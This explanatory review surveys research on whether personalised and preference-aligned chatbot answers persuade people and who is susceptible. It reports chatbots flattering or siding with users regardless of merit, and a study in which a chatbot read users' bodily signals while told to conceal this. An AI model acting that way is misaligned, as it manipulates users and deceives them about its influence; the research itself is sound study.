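# How personalised and preference-aligned chatbot answers persuade people, and who is most susceptible

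## What are personalised and preference-aligned outputs, and how is their persuasive effect measured?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT can fit an answer to the person reading it. Personalisation, also called tailoring, changes the answer according to facts about the user, such as age, job, opinions or earlier conversations. A preference-aligned answer is shaped by training or instructions to match what users, or one particular user, will approve of. Salespeople and political campaigners have fitted messages to their audiences for centuries, but a chatbot can do it cheaply for each person, in the middle of a conversation. Researchers therefore want to know how much this adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness, and whether some people, such as those who are lonely or quick to see threats, are persuaded more than others.

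Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether it isn't unfair to charge drivers for entering the city centre. An answer written for anyone might explain who pays such a charge and what the money could fund, and conclude that its fairness depends on the exemptions. If the chatbot has a note that she is a nurse who works nights and thinks public services need more money, it might reach the same conclusion by discussing how she would get home at six in the morning and what the revenue could do for the buses. Another chatbot has no information about her, but its training rewarded answers that people liked. Her question suggests that she thinks the charge is unfair, so it agrees and says the charge punishes people who have no choice. She may well like this third answer best, but liking an answer doesn't show that it changed what she believes.

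### How a chatbot comes to fit its answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. The chatbot picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The starting text is called the prompt, and the user typically sees only part of it. It usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's question, and it may also contain notes about the user. A note that the user is a nurse on night shifts changes the probabilities of the words that follow, so a chatbot can personalise its answers without any change to the model itself.

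Developers build the language model in two phases (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *Technological folie à deux*). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Post-training then shapes how it answers. In one common method, people first judge sample answers, typically by choosing which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer (Gârbacea, 2026, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*). People cannot judge every answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. They then adjust the language model until its answers get higher predicted scores.

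The approval a model is trained on is usually averaged across many judges. Gârbacea argues that if 60% of the judges like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on the average pushes the model towards directness for everyone. The proposed remedy is to learn each person's preferences, for example by splitting the predicted score into a part that all users share and a part specific to each user. An answer can therefore be preference-aligned without being personalised, like the third reply to the nurse, or it can be both.

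A reward model can also be trained to predict persuasion instead of approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained one on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's belief. At each turn, the model scored at least 12 candidate replies, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. Developers use a similar method to make answers likeable, but the most likeable reply is not necessarily the most persuasive.

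### What an answer can be fitted to

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026), define personalised persuasion as tailoring the content of a persuasive message to someone's own preferences, needs and motivations. Their framework, which Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) summarises, separates demographic information from behavioural information, such as which adverts a person clicks on, and from psychological information, such as values and personality traits. It can come from a survey, from someone's trail of online activity, or from the chat itself, since people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant. Applied to the nurse, the main possibilities look like this:

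| What the answer fits | What the system has to go on | What the answer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Her age, job and income | Work out the cost for someone on night shifts |
| Personality | She tends to think about what could go wrong | Dwell on the harm from traffic if nothing changes |
| Values | She cares about fairness to poorer people | Discuss residents who cannot afford a car |
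| Stated opinion | She thinks the charge is unfair | Answer that objection first, or simply agree with it |
| Memory | Last month she asked about bus times | Bring up her own route to work |
| General approval | Nothing about her, only what past judges liked | Praise the question and take her side |

A chatbot's memory is a feature that stores facts or past conversations and uses them in later answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It can also draw on custom instructions, which the user writes as direct guidance, while other remembered material builds up across conversations. ChatGPT does not search all of these sources for every reply, only when the context seems likely to help.

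Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, used a simple version of the same mechanism. Their program compared the user's question with stored conversations, took the three closest in meaning and placed them in the prompt before the question. How much an answer uses such material depends on the instructions around it. Among the sample prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the ordinary one tells the model to use a memory only where it is clearly relevant, while the aggressive one tells it always to look for a connection to the user's life, even when the question is purely factual. Two chatbots with identical notes about the nurse could therefore tailor their answers to very different degrees.

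*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) groups personalisation techniques into prompting, retrieval of stored information, and training on individual preferences. The first two are easy to switch on and off, which makes them convenient for experiments. Gârbacea thinks they mostly affect the surface of an answer while training has deeper effects, so finding no effect with one technique doesn't mean another would have none.

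Personalisation can change different parts of an answer. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) borrows distinctions from older research on tailored communication. Contextualisation puts a message in a setting the reader knows. Identification addresses the reader by name or picture. Feedback tells readers something about themselves, and content matching chooses the substance of the message according to where the reader stands on the factors that drive the behaviour in question. In the paper's experiment, the assistant had the same pre-written arguments for everybody, but for some participants it explained them through analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. It might, for example, explain road pricing to the nurse by comparing it with a crowded emergency department. Content matching would instead give her a different reason to change her mind, by replacing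 the argument about shopkeepers with one about the cost to night workers.

A chatbot given the user's opinion can use it to support an argument or simply agree with it. In one personalised version, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a model each participant's rating of the issue and written reasons for it, and instructed the model to argue for a fixed position. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user whether or not this is warranted. Wang and colleagues test for two forms of it: siding with a user who is clearly in the wrong, and giving up a neutral stance for one that suits the user's preferences. They put the same question to a model with no user information, with a profile, with memories and with both, and compare the answers. This comparison measures how the model behaves, but not how readers respond. A reader who already agrees with a claim at 70 out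 of 100 might move to 80 after being told she is right, which is a change in belief even though she has not changed sides, or she might enjoy the compliment and stay at 70.

### How an experiment measures a change of mind

To measure persuasion, researchers randomly assign people either to talk to the persuasive chatbot or to join a control group that does not. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinion ratings afterwards. Comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation is not enough, because the survey itself may have made them think about the topic for the first time, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured, and any such drift in opinion affects both.

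Hackenburg and colleagues had adults in the UK rate their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, hold a conversation of two to ten turns, and rate the statements again. Each point on such a scale is called a percentage point (pp). The control group had no persuasive conversation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed their control group a placebo video on an unrelated subject, so that everyone spent time on something. In one experiment, they also asked participants for their opinions again after five weeks, because a lasting change matters more than a brief one.

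Measuring what tailoring contributes takes a third group. Suppose that three groups all start at an average of 50. Afterwards the control group is still at 50, the people who talked to an untailored chatbot are at 58, and those who talked to a tailored one are at 58.4. Then:

- effect of the untailored chatbot: 58 − 50 = 8 pp
- effect of the tailored chatbot: 58.4 − 50 = 8.4 pp
- added effect of tailoring: 58.4 − 58 = 0.4 pp

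A study without the middle group could report only the 8.4, and readers might credit personalisation with the whole effect, although about 95% of it would have occurred without personalisation. Yazan and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which every persuasive conversation was personalised. They conclude that persuasion experiments should include an untailored assistant.

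The untailored version also has to be as good as the tailored one in every other respect. Hackenburg and colleagues handled this by randomising whether the system received the participant's data. Yazan and colleagues fixed the arguments and layout of the answers, but the contextualised answers still ran about 21 words longer. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compares generic and personalised messages with falsely personalised ones, which were fitted to somebody else. This helps separate the effect of a real fit from the effect of a message merely looking personal. However, using only the falsely personalised message as a baseline can exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. If a mismatched message left people at 55 in the example above, the tailored chatbot would beat it by 3.4 pp but would beat the generic one by only 0.4 pp.

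Differences that small are hard to detect, so a small study that finds no added effect has not shown that there is none. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 1,000 people, the gap between two groups has a standard error of about 1.1 pp. Researchers can reduce this error by using ratings from before the conversation to account for much of the spread between people. If that cuts the unexplained standard deviation to 15 points, the standard error falls to about 0.7 pp, but reducing it to 0.2 pp would still take more than 11,000 people in each group.

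The measured effect also depends on what the experimenters ask. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on how persuasive a message seemed to raters, rather than on whether it changed anyone's attitude. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. Reliance, meaning acting on a chatbot's advice, is a third. Yazan and colleagues had participants rate their confidence in a panel of experts from 0 to 100 and decide whether to approve the budget the experts recommended, both before and after a chatbot argued against it. A participant's confidence might drop from 80 to 65 without changing their decision, while someone who follows the advice to save time might believe much the same as before.

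### What makes a person susceptible

Outside the laboratory, a person has to receive a message before they can accept or reject it, a two-step account of persuasion that Chen and colleagues adopt from the political scientist John Zaller. Survey experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part. Susceptibility to chatbots likewise depends on both how much a person uses the system and how much each use moves them. For example, one user might discuss politics with a chatbot once a month and shift by 4 points, while another does so every day and shifts by half a point each time. These shifts may not simply add up, since effects can fade and a repeated argument can become less persuasive, but if they did, the daily user would have moved 15 points after 30 days, compared with 4 for the monthly user. In an experiment with a single conversation, the monthly user would appear more susceptible.

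A moderator is a trait or circumstance that makes an effect larger or smaller for some people than for others. Suppose lonely participants average 55 in the control group and 63 after talking to a chatbot, while everyone else averages 48 and 56. The effect is 8 pp for both, so loneliness is not a moderator, even though the lonely participants end up higher. If they had averaged 66 after talking to the chatbot, their effect would have been 11 pp and loneliness would have been a moderator. Testing whether lonely people respond more to tailoring in particular would require comparing tailored with untailored answers among lonely participants and again among the rest, which takes an even larger sample. Unlike the chatbot, loneliness is not randomly assigned, so if lonely participants are also younger or know less about the topic, either difference could be the reason they move further.

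## Why would a tailored answer feel more relevant or more trustworthy?

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists had explanations for why tailored messages persuade. Readers may examine an argument more closely if it seems to be about their own lives. They may also like or trust a speaker more if the speaker sounds like them.

### Relevance and closer thought

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means how much thought a person gives to an argument. *Never say never*, a paper on persuasive agents in physiotherapy, summarises the model's two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people reason about the content of the message. On the peripheral route, they respond to cues about the persuader, such as confidence, warmth or expressiveness. People are more likely to take the central route when they can concentrate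 and the topic matters to them.

Tailoring could push a reader towards the central route. According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, matching a message to someone's personality, motives, attitudes or identity can make it seem more relevant and lead them to relate it to themselves. Suppose the chatbot mentions night shifts to the nurse who thinks a charge on drivers is unfair. She realises that the charge affects her own journey home and reads the next paragraph carefully. Whether it persuades her then depends on its argument. If it explains that hospital staff on nights are exempt, she has a good reason to reconsider. If it promises that the revenue will improve the buses, she may remember that no bus runs when she finishes work, an objection she would have missed if she had been skimming.

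Thinking more closely about a message therefore makes a strong argument more persuasive and a weak one less so. Suppose an untailored chatbot moves people by 8 percentage points with a strong argument and 4 with a weak one, and tailoring changes these effects to 10 and 2. An experiment that used both kinds of argument in equal numbers would show an average effect of 6 points with or without tailoring, even though tailoring had changed how people read every message.

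A personal detail can also work as a peripheral cue. If the nurse is tired, she may notice that the answer mentions her job, feel that the chatbot understands her situation, and accept the conclusion without checking the reasoning. Then tailoring should help weak arguments about as much as strong ones, and it should help most when she has little energy or interest. An experiment could distinguish the two routes by varying argument quality and tailoring independently.

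### Similarity, agreement and tone

A chatbot can seem familiar even without notes about the user, because language models pick up the style of the text they are given. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reviews studies of this mirroring. One found that 16 language models adapted to their conversation partner's sentence length, use of small grammatical words and repetition of names. In another, which examined 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, the model adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users adopted the model's wording more gradually. Mirroring may well increase trust, but these studies measured the wording of conversations, not users' trust in the chatbot.

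People also tend to like others who share their attitudes, values and traits, a tendency called the similarity-attraction effect. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) attributes this to feeling understood and validated, and cites some evidence that the effect extends to machines. In an online experiment on ranking restaurants, for example, people preferred a system that matched their own dominance or submissiveness, although the match had no effect on persuasiveness.

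That last result shows a gap in the argument that similarity persuades. Similarity can change the nurse's mind only if she extends her trust to a claim she doesn't yet accept. A chatbot could earn that trust by agreeing that public services need money, then argue that the charge would provide it. If it also agrees with her about the charge, she may trust it just as much, but it has given her no new claim to accept.

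Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks, would also make a tailored answer seem more trustworthy. An answer that agrees with the nurse will seem well reasoned to her, and she will look harder for faults in one that doesn't. Augustin and colleagues cite an argument that chatbots can reinforce this bias when people look up health information, since the answers can reflect beliefs contained in the question. Through this bias, agreeable answers would strengthen existing opinions more often than reverse them.

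Emotional matching means fitting the tone to the reader's mood or temperament, for example by acknowledging a worried person's fears before offering a solution. If it works, the same tone should help with some readers and fail with others. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested tone without matching it to the reader. In the study, 360 people each talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots, which sounded optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and thought it less trustworthy and competent, yet they tended to donate more. Across all eight chatbots, personality made no clear difference to donations. A tone that people dislike can apparently still persuade them, so their comfort with a chatbot is a poor guide to its influence.

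### Sharing an opinion and sharing a personality

Eder and colleagues compared similarity of opinion with similarity of personality. They recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK and measured how extroverted each was. Each participant rated four statements about one of five assigned topics, such as space exploration, taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research. The researchers randomly instructed a chatbot, running on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5, to argue for or against a proposal on that topic and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. After three to five minutes of conversation, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales and rated the four statements again.

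Since chance decided the chatbot's side, some people got one that shared their opinion and others got an opponent. The regression results allow a comparison for people who began one point away from neutral on an opinion scale running from −2 to 2. The figures below are averages for supporters and critics of the proposals:

| Outcome | Chatbot shared their opinion | Chatbot opposed it |
|---|---|---|
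| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.13 |
| Competence (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 3.65 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.31 |
| Perceived persuasiveness (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.35 |
| Movement towards the chatbot's side (points) | 0.05 | 0.35 |

People also rated a chatbot as warmer when it agreed with them. Matching their personality had much less effect. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted chatbot similarly, but introverts found the introverted one less trustworthy, competent and warm than extroverts did, the opposite of what similarity-attraction theory predicts. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it harder to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. They also note that most chatbots are outgoing, so people may be used to that manner. For trust, the standardised coefficient was 0.22 for sharing an opinion and −0.07 for sharing a personality.

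People rated the chatbot that agreed with them as more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Confirmation bias can explain the ratings, because people easily find arguments convincing when they already accept the conclusion. Eder and colleagues suggest that language models may be unusually effective when they disagree with people. They doubt that the agreeing chatbot had less effect because participants' opinions were already as extreme as the scale allowed, since only 3% started at the end of the scale.

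A drift back towards neutral could also explain the whole difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots. Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot that took a side, so no control group shows how far strong ratings would have drifted anyway. Suppose every conversation pushed opinions 0.20 points towards the chatbot's side, and people who started one point from neutral also drifted back by 0.15. An opposing chatbot pushes in the same direction as the drift, so opinions would move 0.35 points towards its side. An agreeing chatbot pushes against the drift, so they would move only 0.05 points, and both results match the figures in the table.

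The experiment shows that the side the chatbot argued mattered. People who started out neutral ended about 0.40 points apart depending on that side, equivalent to 10 percentage points. The higher ratings for chatbots that agreed with people are also reliable, because they don't depend on a comparison with an earlier rating. The experiment cannot show whether a chatbot that disagrees with people changes their minds more than one that agrees. It also measured opinions only once after a short chat, and extroversion was the only personality trait it examined.

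### Which traits would tailoring have to fit?

The chatbots in that experiment expressed a personality through their manner, but tailoring can also change the reasons a message gives. In an interview with Bhargava in *Personalized persuasion and the role of AI*, Jacob Teeny describes two adverts for the same phone. The one for introverts presents it as a way to have time alone at a party, and the one for extroverts presents it as a way to connect with others. Each advert has to offer a benefit its reader wants, but it doesn't have to sound introverted or extroverted itself.

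Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages tailored by a language model to people's demographics were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Teeny and Sandra Matz replied that the model had barely personalised the messages, and that they would not expect an effect from using ten simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological characteristics. On this view, tailoring works only when it addresses something the reader cares about, and tailoring to her age or income may not do that. Teeny gives the example, reported by Kellogg Insight, of an advertiser who shows a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan because the genres seem close, when the fan can't stand dragons and elves.

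Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accept that the personalisation was slight and that richer data might work better. But they are puzzled by the dismissal of demographics, because decades of political research link party, race, age and gender to people's attitudes and to how they receive messages. Campaigns can also get demographic data, but rarely psychological profiles. They add that several of the studies supporting Teeny and Matz's position did not directly measure attitude change in a randomised experiment.

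Both sides have a point, because predicting an opinion is different from knowing what would change it. A campaign might guess from the nurse's age and party that she opposes the charge without learning that her objection is about getting home at six in the morning. She might tell a chatbot that herself, so the shortage of psychological data is a smaller obstacle for chatbots than for campaigns.

To test Teeny and Matz's argument, researchers could ask people which of their traits and values matter to them on the issue, then randomly give each person an untailored message, one fitted to something important to them, or one fitted to something accurate but unimportant. The argument predicts that only the message fitted to something important would have more effect than the untailored one. The researchers would have to check that the messages differed as intended and made equally strong arguments.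 They would also need to choose the important traits before seeing the results, since otherwise they could explain away any failure by saying they had picked the wrong trait.

### Why people argue less with an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on how users respond to a chatbot's arguments. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant, and others believed they were talking to an AI. A language model actually wrote all the replies, and it was instructed to argue for the opposite of the participant's view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

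They disagreed openly less often, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino proposes that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with an AI, because many of them think its programming fixes its opinion. Arguing back less makes them easier to persuade, because each rebuttal would have made them think of another reason for their original view.

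Three variations support this explanation. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded. Giving participants the goal of persuading their partner had the same effect. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a one-way message. If the advantage came simply from people thinking an AI was better informed than a person, it should have remained in a one-way message.

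Other research suggests that beliefs about the source also matter. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes work by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more open to opposing views when they believed an AI had written them. The two findings are compatible because people can be willing to hear an opposing view without adopting it.

None of this depends on personalisation, since an untailored chatbot also benefits from the lack of argument. But the lack of argument could change what tailoring adds. A personal detail that makes the nurse think harder should help expose a weak argument, but it should help less if she doesn't bother to voice her objections. If the detail seems to her like an attempt to influence her, though, she might argue when she otherwise wouldn't have. According to Kellogg Insight, Teeny warns that too much personalisation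 can feel invasive.

### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

A tailored answer is least likely to provoke such resistance if the user doesn't notice the tailoring. *Sensed but Not Told*, from November 2026, tested an extreme case, a chatbot that adapted to signals from the user's body. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of the four, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

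When people didn't know about the sensing, it raised the chatbot's average rating for persuasiveness from 2.33 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale. Over all four conversations, sensing was associated with opinions shifting an extra 0.57 points towards the chatbot's side, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 1.07. People moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, compared with 12 of 46 without it.

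It is less clear that reading people's bodily signals made the difference. The chatbot with sensing also had extra instructions, and the researchers did not check whether it inferred emotions correctly. It also behaved differently in ways that were not necessarily tailored to each person. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, against 92% without sensing, and its conversations were slightly shorter. Fewer questions may have given people fewer openings to argue back, which would fit Tomaino's explanation, but the study didn't test this. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would show whether the signals themselves mattered.

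Once participants knew about the sensing, their persuasiveness ratings dropped by about 1.6 points, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. There was no corresponding fall in how far their opinions moved towards the chatbot's side. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with them. Someone in that position has reason to think less of the chatbot but can't tell which of its sentences to discount.

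Another participant, by contrast, thought the chatbot's points "quite valid" but kept the same opinion, which they had held strongly from the start. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate fall in persuasion after the disclosure. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot, rather than the disclosure itself, might have lowered the ratings. Telling a random half of a larger group about the sensing from the beginning would separate these possibilities.

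## Does a message written for one person persuade better than a general one?

A message written for one person should persuade that person better than a general one if readers think harder about messages that concern their own lives, or trust writers who seem to share their outlook. The simplest test uses a single written message, such as an advert, a political statement or a charity appeal. The reader can't reply, so any effect of the tailoring must come from the text alone.

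### Early evidence from ratings

In 2024, Sandra Matz, Jacob Teeny and colleagues published seven experiments on messages written by GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In one experiment, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone adverts. In one pair, the model had written one advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants rated which advert was more effective on an 11-point scale, then filled in a personality questionnaire. For each standard deviation of extraversion, people favoured the extravert's advert by an extra 0.40 standard deviations. The figure was 0.36 for openness to experience, a liking for novelty and ideas, and 0.29 for conscientiousness. Agreeableness made no clear difference. A repeat with 471 people found smaller effects for the same three traits, in the same order, of 0.29, 0.16 and 0.20. Some of these participants learned beforehand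 that an AI had fitted the adverts to different personalities, but this did not significantly weaken the effect.

The team also tried matching messages to people's values. They asked 192 people to divide 100 points among five speeches for climate action, each appealing to a different moral concern. People who cared more about fairness, loyalty or authority gave more points to the matching speech. There was no such pattern for care or purity.

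Effects on what people would pay were less consistent. When 320 people each saw only one iPhone advert and one climate speech, they rated matching messages as more effective but did not offer significantly more money for the phone or the politician's campaign.

Only the last of these seven experiments included a generic message, although *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, which the previous section drew on, cites them as showing that tailored messages consistently beat generic ones. For that experiment, the team invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had. ChatGPT wrote each person an advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike trainers, both fitted to the person's most pronounced trait. Based on the first advert each person saw, the tailored Rome advert scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, and people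 said they would spend $117 more on the trip. The spending estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly $5 to $228. The tailored trainer advert's advantages of 0.17 points and $5 were not significant.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, applied the same idea to politics. They took ten real political adverts that had run on Facebook in the UK and used a language model to score how well each would suit people high in openness. They measured mismatch as the distance between an advert's score and a participant's openness. In two experiments with 440 and 804 people, persuasiveness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 fell by 0.07 and 0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch. When language models rewrote the adverts for people high or low in openness, the falls were smaller, at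 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 for GPT-3's, and the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Simchon and colleagues argue that tiny effects matter when a campaign reaches millions of people. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match brought 2,490 more people in every 100,000 over the midpoint of the scale, and they count these people as persuaded. But the scale measures how persuasive an advert seems, and a voter can give a rival party's advert four out of five and still vote against that party. To defend using ratings, the researchers cite a meta-analysis in which self-reported persuasion correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which leaves about 83% of the variation in those outcomes unexplained.

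### Tests of opinion change

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured opinions instead, and included a general message. Their 8,587 participants gave details such as their age, education and party. For some of them, a web application inserted between one and nine of these details into a prompt, and GPT-4 wrote a message of about 200 words on the spot. Others read a message fitted to false details, or the best general case that GPT-4 could make, and a control group provided the baseline. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points:

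| Issue | General message | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than general ones. That gap could easily be chance, because about 23% of such experiments would show one at least as large even if tailoring made no difference. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the added effect of tailoring, calculated from that 23% figure, is −3.6 to +0.9 points. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a benefit of several points is not plausible for messages like these.

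Tailored messages had a larger effect than the general message only on digital privacy, and that difference was not significant. Messages tailored to the wrong details did equally well on that issue, so accurate tailoring can't explain the difference. On China and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the general one. Hardly any message was persuasive on renewable energy, perhaps because most participants already supported it.

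Giving GPT-4 more information made little difference. Each extra detail was associated with a non-significant gain of 0.13 points, and no single detail worked better than the others. Tailored messages moved people aged 46 or over more than younger people. But the researchers checked six characteristics, so this difference could have appeared by chance, and older participants may have responded more to any message, tailored or not.

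The tailoring was also weak. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the general message to say that the message they read would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. This supports Teeny and Matz's criticism that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found no clear advantage for tailored messages over general ones when both argued against the participant's existing view. One experiment, with 1,862 Americans, concerned immigration, and another, with 1,819, concerned teachers who bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 wrote some participants a general message and others a message that drew on their answers at the start of the survey. These messages, and two kinds of conversation with the model,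 typically moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points relative to the control groups.

Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points. If the general message moved people by 3 points, the researchers would probably have noticed if tailoring had doubled that effect, but missed an increase of a fifth, or 0.6 points.

They also checked how the texts differed. When a program mapped the messages by meaning, the tailored and general ones formed separate clusters. But when GPT-4o summarised each message's main argument in one sentence, the clusters largely overlapped. The researchers wanted this overlap because it meant that neither kind of message had better arguments. It also means that they mainly tested a different presentation of the same case. The nurse who dislikes the charge on drivers, for example, might read the usual argument about congestion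 with a sentence about hospital shifts added, but get no new answer to her worry about getting home at six in the morning.

### Donations and live adverts

Two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* measured donations by 658 and 642 American participants. Each participant read six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep some of it. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three included a general post, one tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to somebody very different. For example, a religious, right-leaning man over 55 would see a post meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

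In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more than general ones, while wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, each correctly tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a general post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one. The gain was statistically significant but only about a quarter of a cent. Because all six posts appeared on the same page and drew on the same ten cents, a tailored post could receive more at the expense of the others without increasing the total a person gave. The experiments don't show what would happen if a person saw only one appeal.

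The researchers suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves. In the first experiment, academically trained writers had to imagine groups they didn't belong to. This could explain an improvement in the human posts, but GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments. If tailoring also helped those posts more in the second experiment, chance or a difference between the samples would be a better explanation.

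In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used paid adverts on Meta's platforms in the UK rather than a survey. Language models wrote the adverts, which promoted a newspaper travel article to women, men, adults under 25 and adults over 54. One version adapted its tone to the audience, another added themes associated with that audience, and a third emphasised the parts of the article that might interest them. The researchers compared these with a general version and a picture without text.

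None of the three kinds of tailoring significantly increased the share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented on the advert. Among older adults, adapting the tone seems to have reduced engagement. About 14% of those who saw that version engaged with it, compared with 19% for the general version and 13% for the picture alone, so the adapted text apparently added little to the picture.

The comparison is less controlled than a true experiment, because Meta's software chose which people within each audience saw an advert, favouring those it predicted would respond. A like or a comment also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Still, real advertisers face the same conditions, and under them wording can change who receives a message as well as how they respond. When El Fraihi and colleagues removed all restrictions on the audience, 63% of the people who saw the picture without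 text were men. Adding text in a tone meant for women cut that to 54%. Text in a tone meant for older adults reduced the share of viewers over 54 from 14% to 8%, the opposite of the intended effect.

### Personality can matter less than the topic

Later studies of personality have also found mixed results. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to write one-line phone adverts for people high in openness or neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). In a study of 400 people, those high in openness liked the openness advert more than other people did, rating it 4.14 against 3.71 on a five-point scale, and were more interested in buying the phone. People high in neuroticism showed no such preference for the advert aimed at them and were, if anything, less keen to buy.

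The openness result compares different people reading the same advert. People high in openness might give higher ratings to any advert for a new gadget, which couldn't be checked without a general advert. The neuroticism result illustrates that a message can name someone's trait without offering them something they want. The same problem arises when a message plays on an anxious person's fears.

*How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* suggests that messages tailored to personality often fail because tailoring can change the strength of the argument as well as its style. In its first study, 189 people in China compared messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination that GPT-4 had written for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. People preferred the message that matched them in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, vaccination with conscientiousness.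 The smartwatch advert for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and gave little detail about what it did, while the advert for people low in openness mentioned health data, calls and payments.

The researchers then told GPT-4 which features every message had to cover. With 219 new participants, matching effects appeared in nearly all the comparisons, with standardised differences of 0.32 to 0.45. A third study, with 210 people and five other topics, found matching effects in 16 of 18 comparisons. Those 18 comparisons came from three closely related ratings for each of six pairs of messages, so they were not separate tests. Still, the improvement suggests that a tailored message needs to keep the strong points that a general message would make.

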